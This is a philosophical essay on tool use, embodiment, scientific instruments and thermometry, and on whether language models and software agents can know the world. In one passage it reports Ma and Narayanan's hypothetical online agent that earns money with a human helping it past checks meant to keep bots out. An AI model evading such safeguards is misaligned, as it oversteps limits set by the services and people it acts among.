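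In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer question the original result. The experimenters mapped the visual fields by moving food towards the hand, so a cell that fired earlier after raking might have been responding to the prospect of food, or to a slight tensing of the muscles, which they didn't record. The visual responses disappeared when the experimenters used something inedible. They also didn't measure whether the fields had grown by the length of the rake, as one would expect if the rake had become a longer arm.

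Experiments with people raise a similar doubt. Nicholas Holmes and colleagues asked people holding a long tool in each hand to say where they felt a vibration, while lights flashed near the handle, middle or tip of the tool. After people had used the tips, lights there affected their sense of touch more than lights near the middle. If the tool were perceived as a longer arm, lights near the middle should matter too, so using a tool may mainly draw attention to the part being used.

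The choice of tool can change how someone perceives the same object. After brain damage, a patient known as P.P. neglected the left side of the space close to her body, and when she tried to mark the middle of a nearby line, she put the mark too far to the right. She could find the middle of a distant line accurately with a laser pointer, but when she used a long stick on the same line, she went too far to the right again. The stick seems to have brought the line into the space that her brain handled badly. But Maravita and Iriki also describe a patient who did worse with a stick than with a pointer at both distances, so reaching may matter more than distance.

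### Feeling along a stick

The neuroscientist Luke Miller noticed, while playing with a curtain rod at home, that he could tell where along its length it had hit something, according to Scientific American's *The Brain Senses Touch beyond the Body*. In 2018, he and his colleagues showed that people can do this accurately with a wooden rod. The information comes from the rod's vibrations. Any rod has several natural patterns of vibration, each with points that stay still. A blow at one of those points doesn't set off that pattern, so the mixture of vibrations that reaches the hand depends on where the blow landed. In a computer model of the hand's touch receptors, the precise timing of nerve impulses predicted people's answers well, but the overall rate of impulses did not. Miller says people can locate touches accurately even on a tool six metres long.

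Longo, Forde and colleagues (2026), in *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions*, extended the test to a surface. Twenty people held a wooden board 23 centimetres square behind a screen while an experimenter tapped it at 36 points. They clicked on a picture of the board to show where they felt each tap. When the tap moved 10 centimetres across the line of the hand, their answers moved 8.4 centimetres on average, but only 4.3 when it moved the same distance along that line. Another 18 people did the task with the forearm turned through 90 degrees, and the more accurate direction turned with the hand. Touch on the skin of the hand has a similar bias, which suggests that the brain locates taps on the board partly by the methods it uses for the skin.

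Brain recordings support the same conclusion. *Somatosensory Cortex Efficiently Processes Touch Located Beyond the Body* reports that the cortex locates touches on a rod and on the arm in similar stages. Makin and Krakauer reasonably find this unsurprising, since everything people feel through a rod reaches the brain from receptors in the hand. The experiments show that people can use a rod to gather information about places their hand isn't touching. An inferential theorist would say that the brain infers the place of contact from the vibrations, while a Gibsonian would say that the vibrations specify it. Neither explanation requires the brain to mistake the rod for part of the body.

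### Artificial hands and litter pickers

If people come to treat a mastered tool as a hand, expert users' brains should respond to the two more similarly than beginners' brains do. In *Is an artificial limb embodied as a hand?*, Maimon-Mor and Makin (2020) scanned 32 people missing a hand and 24 people with two hands while they looked at pictures of hands, tools, lifelike artificial hands, and artificial limbs such as hooks. The scans measured activity in a visual area that responds strongly to bodies. In two-handed people, the response to lifelike artificial hands was closest to the response to real hands, and the response to hooks was closest to the response to tools. In people missing a hand, the responses to the two kinds of artificial limb grouped together, apart from those to hands and tools.

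Artificial limbs formed a more distinct group in people who used one more in daily life (correlation 0.43). Daily use had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how much more the response to artificial limbs resembled the response to hands than the response to tools. People also responded to their own artificial limb in a less hand-like way than two-handed people responded to a similar-looking one.

Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Tool Users Show Increased Differentiation between Visual Representations*, found the same tendency in seven people who regularly picked up litter with a long gripping tool. When they watched videos of hands and gripping tools in use, their brain activity differed more between hands and their own kind of tool than the brain activity of 12 novices did. The difference was reliable in five of the seven experts individually.

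Makin worked on both studies, which tested what people saw rather than how they moved, so the brain could still use some of the same processes to control a gripper and a hand. But the results count against the simple idea that mastering a tool means coming to perceive it as a body part. A sensorimotor enactivist has no reason to expect this, because a gripper opens, turns and transmits vibrations differently from a hand. Someone who has mastered the gripper's sensorimotor contingencies should be better at telling the two apart.

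### Otto's notebook

Clark and the philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a tool can be part of the mind. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose a button, whereas imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players therefore turn shapes on the screen to find out whether they will fit. If a brain implant did the same job, most people would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the turning on the screen differently just because it happens outside the skull.

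Clark and Chalmers' best-known example is about memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They count the notebook, though not every written source, because Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says without checking.

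Adams and Aizawa object that being coupled to a process is not the same as being part of it. In an old air conditioner, Freon evaporates in a coil connected by pipes to a compressor, but the evaporation doesn't spread to the compressor. Similarly, Otto's brain may do all the remembering when he uses his notebook. They add that written words have meaning only because people have agreed on it, whereas they think brain states have meaning without such agreement. Human memory also has characteristic quirks that a notebook lacks, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list.

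Clark replies that the notebook counts as memory because of how it guides what Otto does. Coupling only makes it part of Otto's system rather than someone else's. It doesn't matter that the notebook can't think by itself, since a single neuron can't either. The notebook also doesn't need the quirks of human memory, because a Martian could remember things without them.

The Martian example is a good reason not to define memory by human quirks, but the philosopher Mark Sprevak points out that a definition loose enough to include every possible Martian may also include books that Otto owns and has never opened. Clark and Chalmers can exclude these books by requiring trust and constant use, but then they need a reason why a Martian's memory must meet the same conditions. Other defenders, such as Richard Menary, stop comparing tools with memory. They argue that people do long multiplication on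 paper precisely because paper works differently from a brain, and that the whole activity is the thinking. This avoids the problem of quirks, but they must again explain why the paper is part of the thinking and not just an aid to it.

This dispute is about whether Otto knew the address before he opened the notebook, and where that knowledge was. It matters less than one might expect to the question of what people know, because either way Otto ends up knowing the same address as Inga.

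### Beyond what anyone can sense

People can check some tools with their own senses. Otto can check his notebook by walking to 53rd Street, and a person with a cane can bend down and touch the kerb. But X-rays are invisible, so nobody can check an X-ray detector by looking at them. The American physicist Percy Bridgman faced a similar problem when he produced pressures so high that the existing gauges failed. He had to invent new gauges, and it wasn't obvious that they measured the same thing as the old ones.

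In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman concluded that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". His main argument came from Einstein's work on simultaneity. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't, until Einstein asked how anyone would establish this and showed that observers in relative motion would get different answers. Bridgman thought physicists could avoid such surprises by never giving a concept more meaning than their measurements supply. A builder measures a room by laying a rod along it, and an astronomer measures the distance to a star using light. Bridgman considered these two separate concepts of length, which people call by one word because the results agree wherever both methods work.

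Bridgman's view that each way of measuring defines its own concept is a useful warning against assuming that an instrument will stay reliable under new conditions. As a theory of meaning, though, it makes disagreement between instruments hard to understand. If two gauges define two concepts, their readings can't contradict each other, and neither gauge can be wrong about its own concept. Yet Bridgman worked hard to find out which gauges were accurate.

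Bas van Fraassen takes claims about unobservable things literally, but he thinks scientists don't have to believe them. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argues that accepting a theory only requires believing that it is empirically adequate, meaning that what it implies about observable things is true. Something is observable if a person could perceive it unaided under suitable conditions. The moons of Jupiter are observable because an astronaut could go and look at them. An electron isn't, even if it leaves a visible trail of droplets in a cloud chamber.

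His argument is partly about risk. A true theory must be empirically adequate, but an empirically adequate theory may be false, so

P(theory is true) ≤ P(theory is empirically adequate)

Someone who believes in electrons takes a further risk of being wrong, and no observation could show whether electrons exist, because a rival theory without them might imply all the same observations. Van Fraassen says science can do without such belief, though he doesn't call it irrational.

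On this view, the human body, which van Fraassen describes as "a certain kind of measuring apparatus", sets the limits of what one has to believe. Paul Churchland imagined people born with an electron microscope in place of the left eye. Viruses would be observable for them, though they would see the same image that other people see on the screen of a laboratory microscope. Van Fraassen can reply that "observable" means observable by us, and that the limits of the observable would change if such people joined our community. But it is hard to see why the same image should be better evidence when the microscope is in someone's head than when it is in a laboratory.

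In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking says one reason to believe in things too small to see is that experimenters can use them. Physicists at Stanford who were looking for fractions of the electron's charge changed the charge on a tiny niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking argued that people have as good a reason to believe in the particles they can spray as in the ball they spray them on. The physicists learned by acting on the ball as well as observing it.

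The other reason to trust what an instrument shows is that instruments that work in unrelated ways agree. Electron microscopes show small dark bodies in blood platelets. To find out whether the microscope was creating them, biologists put platelets on a metal grid with labelled squares and looked at the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which uses light. The bodies were in the same places. If an image had 100 possible positions and each microscope produced ten false spots at random, the chance that all ten would match would be about one in 17 trillion.

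That calculation assumes that the instruments have no common source of error. From the 1950s, electron microscopes in many laboratories showed folded structures called mesosomes inside bacteria. Most biologists came to think that these were damage from the chemicals used to prepare the cells, because they were largely absent from rapidly frozen cells. Using a different microscope on the same damaged cells wouldn't have revealed the error. Van Fraassen adds that scientists adjust instruments until their results agree and discard those that don't, which makes agreement less surprising. This is a good reason to ask how a particular agreement came about, but it doesn't explain why instruments agree about a new specimen that nobody used to adjust them.

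### How thermometers came to measure temperature

A new instrument needs a standard to be tested against, and sometimes there is none. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) examines this problem in the case of early thermoscopes, which were tubes without a numbered scale. People originally judged temperature by touch, and they trusted thermoscopes because the level usually changed as expected when things felt warmer. But if someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then moves both to lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermoscope shows a single level. People concluded that their sense of touch was wrong, although they had relied on it to decide that thermoscopes could be trusted.

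To make a numbered scale, instrument makers needed fixed points, but the temperature of boiling water varied more than they had hoped. One eighteenth-century thermometer by George Adams marks water as beginning to boil at 204 °F and boiling vehemently at 212 °F. Experimenters found that the temperature of the steam above the water was steadier at a given air pressure, so they used that instead. They could then divide the interval between freezing and boiling into 100 equal parts.

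But thermometers with different liquids still disagreed between those points. Chang reproduces figures that the French physicist Gabriel Lamé published in 1836:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each row gives the three thermometers' readings at the same temperature. At most one of the liquids could be expanding evenly as it warmed. To find out which, an experimenter would have to plot each liquid's volume against the true temperature, but nobody could measure the true temperature without already knowing which thermometer to trust.

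In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to test thermometers without relying on another thermometer, by mixing hot and cold water. He reasoned that equal weights of water at 0 and 100 degrees should produce a mixture at 50, so a good thermometer should read 50 in it. Of the liquids he tried in his thermometers, mercury came closest. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature, which he could not check without a thermometer he already trusted.

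Victor Regnault made more progress in the 1840s by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, since a bath can't have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 250 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 253.00 and one made of ordinary glass read 250.05. At 350 degrees, they read 360.50 and 354.00. They disagreed because the glass expanded too, and different kinds of glass expanded differently. Air thermometers agreed to within a few tenths of a degree, even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities.

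Regnault could therefore reject mercury as the standard for precise work without knowing any true temperatures. He could not show that air thermometers were accurate, because thermometers of one type might all be wrong in the same way.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition that didn't depend on any substance. He eventually defined the ratio of two temperatures by an ideal heat engine working between them:

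T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Here *Q*₁ is the heat the engine takes in at the higher temperature, *T*₁, and *Q*₂ is the heat it gives out at the lower temperature, *T*₂. An engine that took in 373 joules at the boiling point of water would give out 273 at the freezing point, whatever it was made of.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and James Joule worked out how far an air thermometer departs from this scale. They forced air through a porous plug and measured how much it cooled. They had to use ordinary thermometers, which were themselves uncorrected, but errors in these had little effect on the result. The correction for air was only a few hundredths of a degree between freezing and boiling, so a 1% error in the measured cooling would have changed it by less than a thousandth of a degree. An experimenter can then correct the thermometer, repeat the measurement and get a better correction.

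Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they have some reason to trust, use it to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. The process works if successive corrections get smaller and other methods lead to the same result, but it doesn't prove that the starting point was sound.

Physicists formally required such agreement before they redefined the kelvin in 2019. The unit is now defined by a fixed value of the Boltzmann constant, 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, which relates temperature to energy. The international committee for thermometry had asked for accurate measurements of the constant by at least two fundamentally different methods. One team measured the speed of sound in a gas, another the random electrical noise in a resistor, and their values agreed to within a few parts per million.

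### Does the knowledge keep the mark of the instrument?

Ronald Giere thinks that scientific knowledge never becomes fully independent of instruments. In *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), he compares instruments to colour vision. People and pigeons see the same petals differently, and neither view is free of perspective. Similarly, gamma-ray and infrared telescopes produce different images of the centre of the galaxy. Giere concludes that scientists can say what the world is like only according to a particular instrument or theory.

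The telescopes show that each instrument gives partial information, but this isn't enough to support his conclusion. An infrared telescope doesn't detect gamma rays, so its picture is incomplete. But the claim that a region gives off a certain amount of infrared is still true or false, and someone who only has a gamma-ray telescope can understand and accept it. Anjan Chakravartty makes a similar objection, arguing that how a thing affects a given detector is a fact about the thing that doesn't depend on anyone's perspective.

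Michela Massimi's *Perspectival Realism* (2022) is less vulnerable to this objection, because she denies that facts depend on perspectives. She argues that people always learn facts from within a particular historical situation, using the instruments and models available to them, and that comparing perspectives helps them find out which phenomena are real. One of her examples is the charge of the electron. In the 1890s, J. J. Thomson estimated it from clouds of charged droplets, and his early values were much too high. In 1901, Max Planck calculated it from the radiation given off by hot bodies and got a value about 2% below today's. The two men had very different ideas about what electricity was, but both were estimating the same quantity, so later physicists could check one result against the other.

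Massimi's position is persuasive as an account of how people find things out. But if droplets and radiation reveal the same charge, then what physicists know about it no longer seems to belong to either perspective. In that case, her position differs from ordinary scientific realism mainly in its emphasis on where knowledge came from. Van Fraassen would add that agreement between methods shows only that a theory is empirically adequate. The history of the thermometer does not refute him, since people can use the kelvin successfully without believing in molecules.

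For those who do accept claims about unobservable things, the history of the thermometer suggests that a concept becomes independent of an instrument to the extent that its users can identify the instrument's errors and correct them by methods that don't share its weaknesses. If "temperature" meant the reading of a mercury thermometer, it would make no sense to say that mercury thermometers read too high. Regnault's readings gave people a reason to say so, and Thomson's definition made clear what the error was. This independence takes theory as well as measurement. The kelvin, for example, depends on thermodynamics, though no longer on mercury or glass.

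The body and its instruments can still affect which questions people think to ask. Creatures that couldn't feel warmth might never have made a thermoscope. But if they built engines, they could discover the same law, and they would find that water boils at about 1.37 times the temperature at which it freezes.

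## Can a system without a body know the world?

People born blind can learn from others that school buses are yellow, but they also learn by touching, hearing and moving around. A large language model has far fewer ways to learn about the world. It is a program that learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Its makers then usually train it to answer questions and carry out tasks, and many newer models also learn from images. If such a system knows anything about sponges, it learned it without ever touching one. Whether it is conscious is a separate question, since a system might be right about the world without experiencing anything.

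### Predicting the traffic lights

The philosopher and psychologist Anthony Chemero accepts that computers are intelligent in the sense that they can solve complex problems, which he thinks they have been able to do for years (Chemero, *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*, 2023). But he denies that language models know what their sentences mean, because the models "don't give a damn" (University of Cincinnati, *AI not intelligent like its maker*, 2023). He argues that the world matters to people because they are living beings who have to survive among other people and things, while nothing matters to a language model.

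As an argument about knowledge, Chemero's argument needs the premise that a system can't know about things unless something matters to it. People know plenty of things they don't care about, such as the capital of a country they will never visit. Chemero could reply that they learned words like "city" while living a life in which many things mattered to them. That is plausible, but it describes how people come to understand words, and he would still have to show that a system couldn't come to understand them another way.

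Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) give two further arguments in *LLMs don't know anything*. One is that language models are tools. A map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic, though their users may have that knowledge or skill. But being a tool doesn't seem to rule out knowledge. People breed and train guide dogs for human purposes, and a guide dog can know the way home. Goddu and colleagues would presumably answer that a dog also has purposes of its own. The argument then depends on whether language models are agents, and the comparison with maps doesn't settle that.

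Their other argument starts from coloured lights on a wall, which go green, yellow, red, over and over. Someone could learn to predict the next colour without knowing that the lights come from a traffic light outside, or what would change the sequence. The argument has three premises:

1. Knowledge of the world depends on understanding that one thing makes another happen.
2. No amount of predicting from observations can provide this understanding.
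3. Language models only predict.

The second premise is right about the lights, for the same reason that looking into a room can't reveal whether the lamp controls the fan. But much text, such as repair manuals and laboratory reports, describes what people did and what happened next. Goddu and colleagues themselves think that children get the idea of a cause from other people's goal-directed actions as well as their own, so they need to explain why reading about such actions can't help a model. The third premise also needs more support. Hussain, Mata and Wulff object in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that people who call language models "just" predictors of the next word don't specify which capacity the models lack.

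Language models' fluency is awkward for life-based enactivists, who had long held that using language well requires a living creature's point of view. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that either language models make sense of the world without living bodies, or using language that well doesn't require sense-making. The essay accepts the first option and calls the models a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker. Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023) are closer to the second, since they attribute the models' success to meaning already embedded in common patterns of language use.

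The second option seems safer for enactivists. People might use language by making sense of the world even if machines don't, just as birds fly by flapping even though aeroplanes don't. But enactivists who accept this can no longer treat fluent language as proof that the speaker is making sense of anything.

### Thinking without senses

In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence floating in the air, seeing nothing, with his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought this man would still know that he existed. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) imagines a more extreme case, a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses or even mental images. He disputes the argument that language models can't think because they have no senses and all thinking requires having had some.

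Chalmers argues that we can conceive of a pure thinker doing arithmetic, for example proving that there are infinitely many primes, and that what we can conceive is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He looks for such a reason in Barsalou's theory of concepts and in the embodied, enactive and extended theories of mind. He replies to each that the evidence suggests some thinking involves the senses, the body or tools, but ruling out a pure thinker would require that all thinking does.

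This is a good reply to anyone who makes the universal claim, but it is weaker where it moves from what is conceivable to what is possible. Someone who knows no chemistry can conceive of water without hydrogen, even though it is impossible. Thinking might also have a hidden nature that rules out pure thinkers. Chalmers allows for this, but he sees no good candidate for a hidden nature that would tie thinking to the senses.

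Even if pure thinkers are possible, they would know very little about the world. A pure thinker could suppose that something causes its thoughts and make up theories about what that is, but it would have few ways to test them. It couldn't fully grasp the concepts *red* or *walking*, and it couldn't think about Barack Obama in particular, because nothing would connect it to him.

Chalmers then supposes that a pure thinker can also read and write. It could learn the name "Obama" as people learn the names of those they never meet, through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. It could also learn history and science by being told. It would still have only a partial grasp of colours, bodily actions and perhaps space. Chalmers argues that a lack of senses is no reason to deny that a language model thinks, though he doesn't claim that any existing one does. On his account, knowledge of the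 world still depends on bodies, since somebody in the chain had to meet Obama, but the thinker doesn't need a body of its own.

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs only patterns in data. For the other three, an agent needs grounding (a consistent connection between symbols and something outside them) and has to act and get feedback, but that feedback can come from a digital environment. Since none of the four requires a body, they conclude that intelligence doesn't either.

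Ma and Narayanan give the example of a software agent that has to earn money online. It could write small programs, sell them, compare the returns and do more of what worked. A cooperative human would transfer the money and get the agent past checks designed to keep bots out. The agent therefore relies on a human body wherever it needs one, but Ma and Narayanan insist that all the ideas have to come from the agent.

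Ma and Narayanan's argument also depends heavily on defining embodiment as presence in physical space. Weinstein and LaValle define a robot's body mathematically as whatever determines how its commands change things and what readings it gets back, so the online agent would have a body of sorts under their definition. Critics also object that physical intuition requires a body. Ma and Narayanan answer that this may be true, but that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. Their argument could therefore succeed without showing that a bodiless agent can know much about the physical world.

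### What text leaves out

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (Pavlick, 2023) describes how to test whether grounding matters for a given question by comparing models that have it with models that don't. If there is no measurable difference, there is little reason to think grounding matters for that question. Chalmers cites studies by Pavlick and others suggesting that a model trained on text about colours arranges them in nearly the same way as one that also learned from images.

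Other features of words show larger differences. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 words that people had already rated. The questions included how pleasant a thing is, and how much one experiences it by smelling it or through actions of the legs. For seven features that don't directly concern the senses or movement, such as pleasantness, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. For 11 sensory and motor features, it was only 0.35 and 0.57. Some features changed much more than others between the two models:

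| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | over 0.90 | over 0.90 |
| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through foot and leg actions | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, which may explain its improvement. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) added Google's text-only PaLM and its image-trained Gemini in the journal version of the study, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. In both families, the image-trained model improved most on the features that people associate most closely with sight. The strength of this association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. But the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the images.

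The title of the journal version fits the text-only models better than it fits GPT-4. For four of the six senses and two of the five body parts, Xu and colleagues found no evidence that GPT-4's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's did. The other three models didn't meet this standard for any of them.

The ratings are also an indirect measure of knowledge. People answered from their own experience, while the models had to estimate what people would answer. A model could misjudge how strongly people associate flowers with their hands and still know what flowers are. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) raises a further difficulty. Language may already contain a great deal of sensory information, in which case a text-only model would be learning from what people have sensed.

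Newer models do better at rating words but not at every task of this kind. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on abstract words such as "justice". In one task, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 features. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's. The estimated maximum was 0.87, because people differ in their own ratings. Larger models did better, but on sensory features the models still agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another.

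In another task, the models listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and motor properties, emotions and inner states, social properties, and verbal associations. Models gave more verbal associations than people do and fewer emotions and inner states. They also differed from people in which words prompted which kind of answer. The best correlation with people's answers on this measure was about 0.38, against an estimated maximum of 0.97, and GPT-5.4 reached only 0.30. Larger models were not reliably better, and training on images didn't close the gap.

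So recent models can usually recognise which abstract words relate to emotion or the senses, but unlike people, they don't bring up those connections unprompted. In the terms of the bachelor example, this is better evidence of a different conception of justice than of a different concept. It isn't clear that lacking a body causes this difference. Models trained only to predict text were moderately closer to people, so some of the gap probably comes from the further training companies use to turn them into assistants.

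### Learning from other people's experiments

Someone watching the lights on the wall learns only the probability of the next observation given the earlier ones. According to Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, predicting text can teach a model three other kinds of probability, because text describes actions as well as observations:

- P(next observation | history, action), as in "She let go of the glass and it ..."
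- P(action | history, next observation), as in "The glass was in pieces because she had ..."
- P(action | history, goal), as in "To get the lid off, she ..."

This explains how a model could learn what usually follows an action, but not how it could learn something nobody has written down. For that, it would have to run its own experiment.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a program can learn to do this purely by copying. Each round had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed what changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best variable to set. During training, the learner predicted the expert's next action but never acted itself.

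In the training rounds, D never affected E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the learner act in systems where E was affected mainly through D. It set each variable in turn, used the results to choose the right one, and earned close to the highest possible reward. Simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the best result so far, matched its choices less well. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The learner experimented on just those five, even when that combination had never occurred in training.

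Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, was given the task of finding out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. In its four worked examples, the answer was always one of the same two features. Chinchilla could still experiment and discover that the answer was now the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

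These results count against the second premise of the traffic-light argument, at least for text that reports interventions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the data in a scientific paper don't become merely observational because someone reads the paper instead of writing it. But the learner still had to act when it met a new system, because it couldn't discover the links just by watching. Goddu and colleagues could also say that the learner doesn't really understand what making something happen is, but they would then need to identify something an agent with that understanding can do that this learner can't.

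The systems in this experiment were small, and the learner always knew which variables it could set. Later studies found that language models often explore poorly. In 2024, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly between options that gave rewards with unknown probabilities. Only GPT-4 tried the options enough before settling on one, and only when it reasoned step by step and received a summary of its past results. In 2025, Thomas Schmied and colleagues found that small language models also settled too early, but explored more after training on the results of their own choices. These models are old, so their failures are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

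The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of exploration. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what the goal is by acting. A system that succeeds can learn about an unfamiliar environment by acting on it. Failure would not show that a system needs a body, since people also play these games through a screen and a few controls. An enactivist could reply that people draw on a lifetime of handling objects when they play.

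### Whose experience?

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to more reward. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) argue that agents should learn from their own experience because the world is too large and changeable for any fixed dataset to cover. They extend the traffic-light example by supposing that the light breaks. A system that has only learned to predict the sequence then has "nothing to fall back on", whereas one that has learned by acting can investigate.

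This worry is reasonable for a system that has only seen videos of working traffic lights, but less convincing for one that has read a driving manual, which explains what to do when the lights fail. A better reason to favour an agent's own experience is that a learner who only copies experts rarely sees the consequences of its own mistakes. Lampinen and colleagues agree that active learning can be much more efficient, and they expect models to experiment more reliably if they also train by acting.

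Rafiee and Sutton acknowledge that reinforcement learning doesn't fully satisfy enactivists. The designer decides what counts as a reward, whereas an organism's standards of success come from its need to keep itself alive. Rafiee and Sutton suggest that self-maintenance in a machine could involve its battery, its hardware or its learned skills. Maintaining itself may matter to whether a machine has purposes of its own, but it matters less to what the machine knows, since a robot that recharged itself would not learn more about sponges by doing so than one whose owner plugged it in.

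### Software agents and robots

A language model becomes a software agent when it can use tools, for example to run commands on a computer, and receives the results as new input. An agent fixing a program might run it, read the error message, change a line and run it again. This is an action-perception loop in the basic sense. The agent also deals with something like sensorimotor contingencies, since scrolling down brings new text into view and deleting a file changes the list of files. If a file changes unexpectedly, the agent can check its record of commands to see whether it made the change, so the record works roughly like an efference copy.

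A software agent is less tightly coupled to its environment than a hand is to a sponge. The hand and sponge push on each other the whole time, while the agent typically issues a command and waits for the result. The agent also lacks most of what O'Regan and Noë call grabbiness, because somebody can change a file without the change drawing the agent's attention. But these are differences of degree, and a designer could reduce them by sending the agent a constant stream of updates.

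Writers who accept these facts disagree about whether such an agent is embodied. Congdon (2025), in *Embodied Cognition and the Tokenverse*, leans towards saying it is not, because there is a clear line between the model and its environment, and in strongly embodied cognition the body is part of the thinking. Ma and Narayanan think it has an action-perception loop but no body. Zhu counts a digital agent's interface and tools as a form of embodiment, alongside a robot's sensors and motors. Rafiee and Sutton leave the question open.

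Not all the main theories need an answer to this question. On the inferential view, the agent needs input and ways to get more evidence, and it has both. A Gibsonian could say that a file affords editing to an agent with permission to change it. A sensorimotor enactivist could credit the agent with mastering the contingencies of files, though not those of seeing or touching. Only life-based enactivists have a clear reason to deny that it is a cognitive agent at all, which is that it doesn't maintain itself.

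It seems more useful to ask which parts of the world the agent can act on and observe. It can check a claim about a program by running the program, but it has to take a claim about a sponge on trust unless someone gives it an instrument that can squeeze one.

Knowledge from text and images can help robots with physical tasks. In 2023, Google DeepMind took models trained on text and images from the web and trained them further on recordings of robots, with the movements written as strings of numbers. The resulting system, RT-2, succeeded in 62% of tests in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier system without the web training. When asked for something to use as a hammer, it could pick out a rock. But it learned no new kinds of movement from the web and could use only those in the robot recordings. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that text is a poor source of information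 about movement.

Later controllers can do more. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in. Learning by trial and error is still difficult for robots because a real kitchen is hard to reset after each mistake. In October 2026, Zhu still listed transferring skills between different bodies as a major challenge.

People had produced much of the movement data for both RT-2 and the tidying robots by steering robots through the tasks. The controllers therefore learned partly from movements that somebody else chose, as Held's passengers were supposed to. Unlike the kittens in the gondola, the controllers had a record of which movement went with which change in the view.
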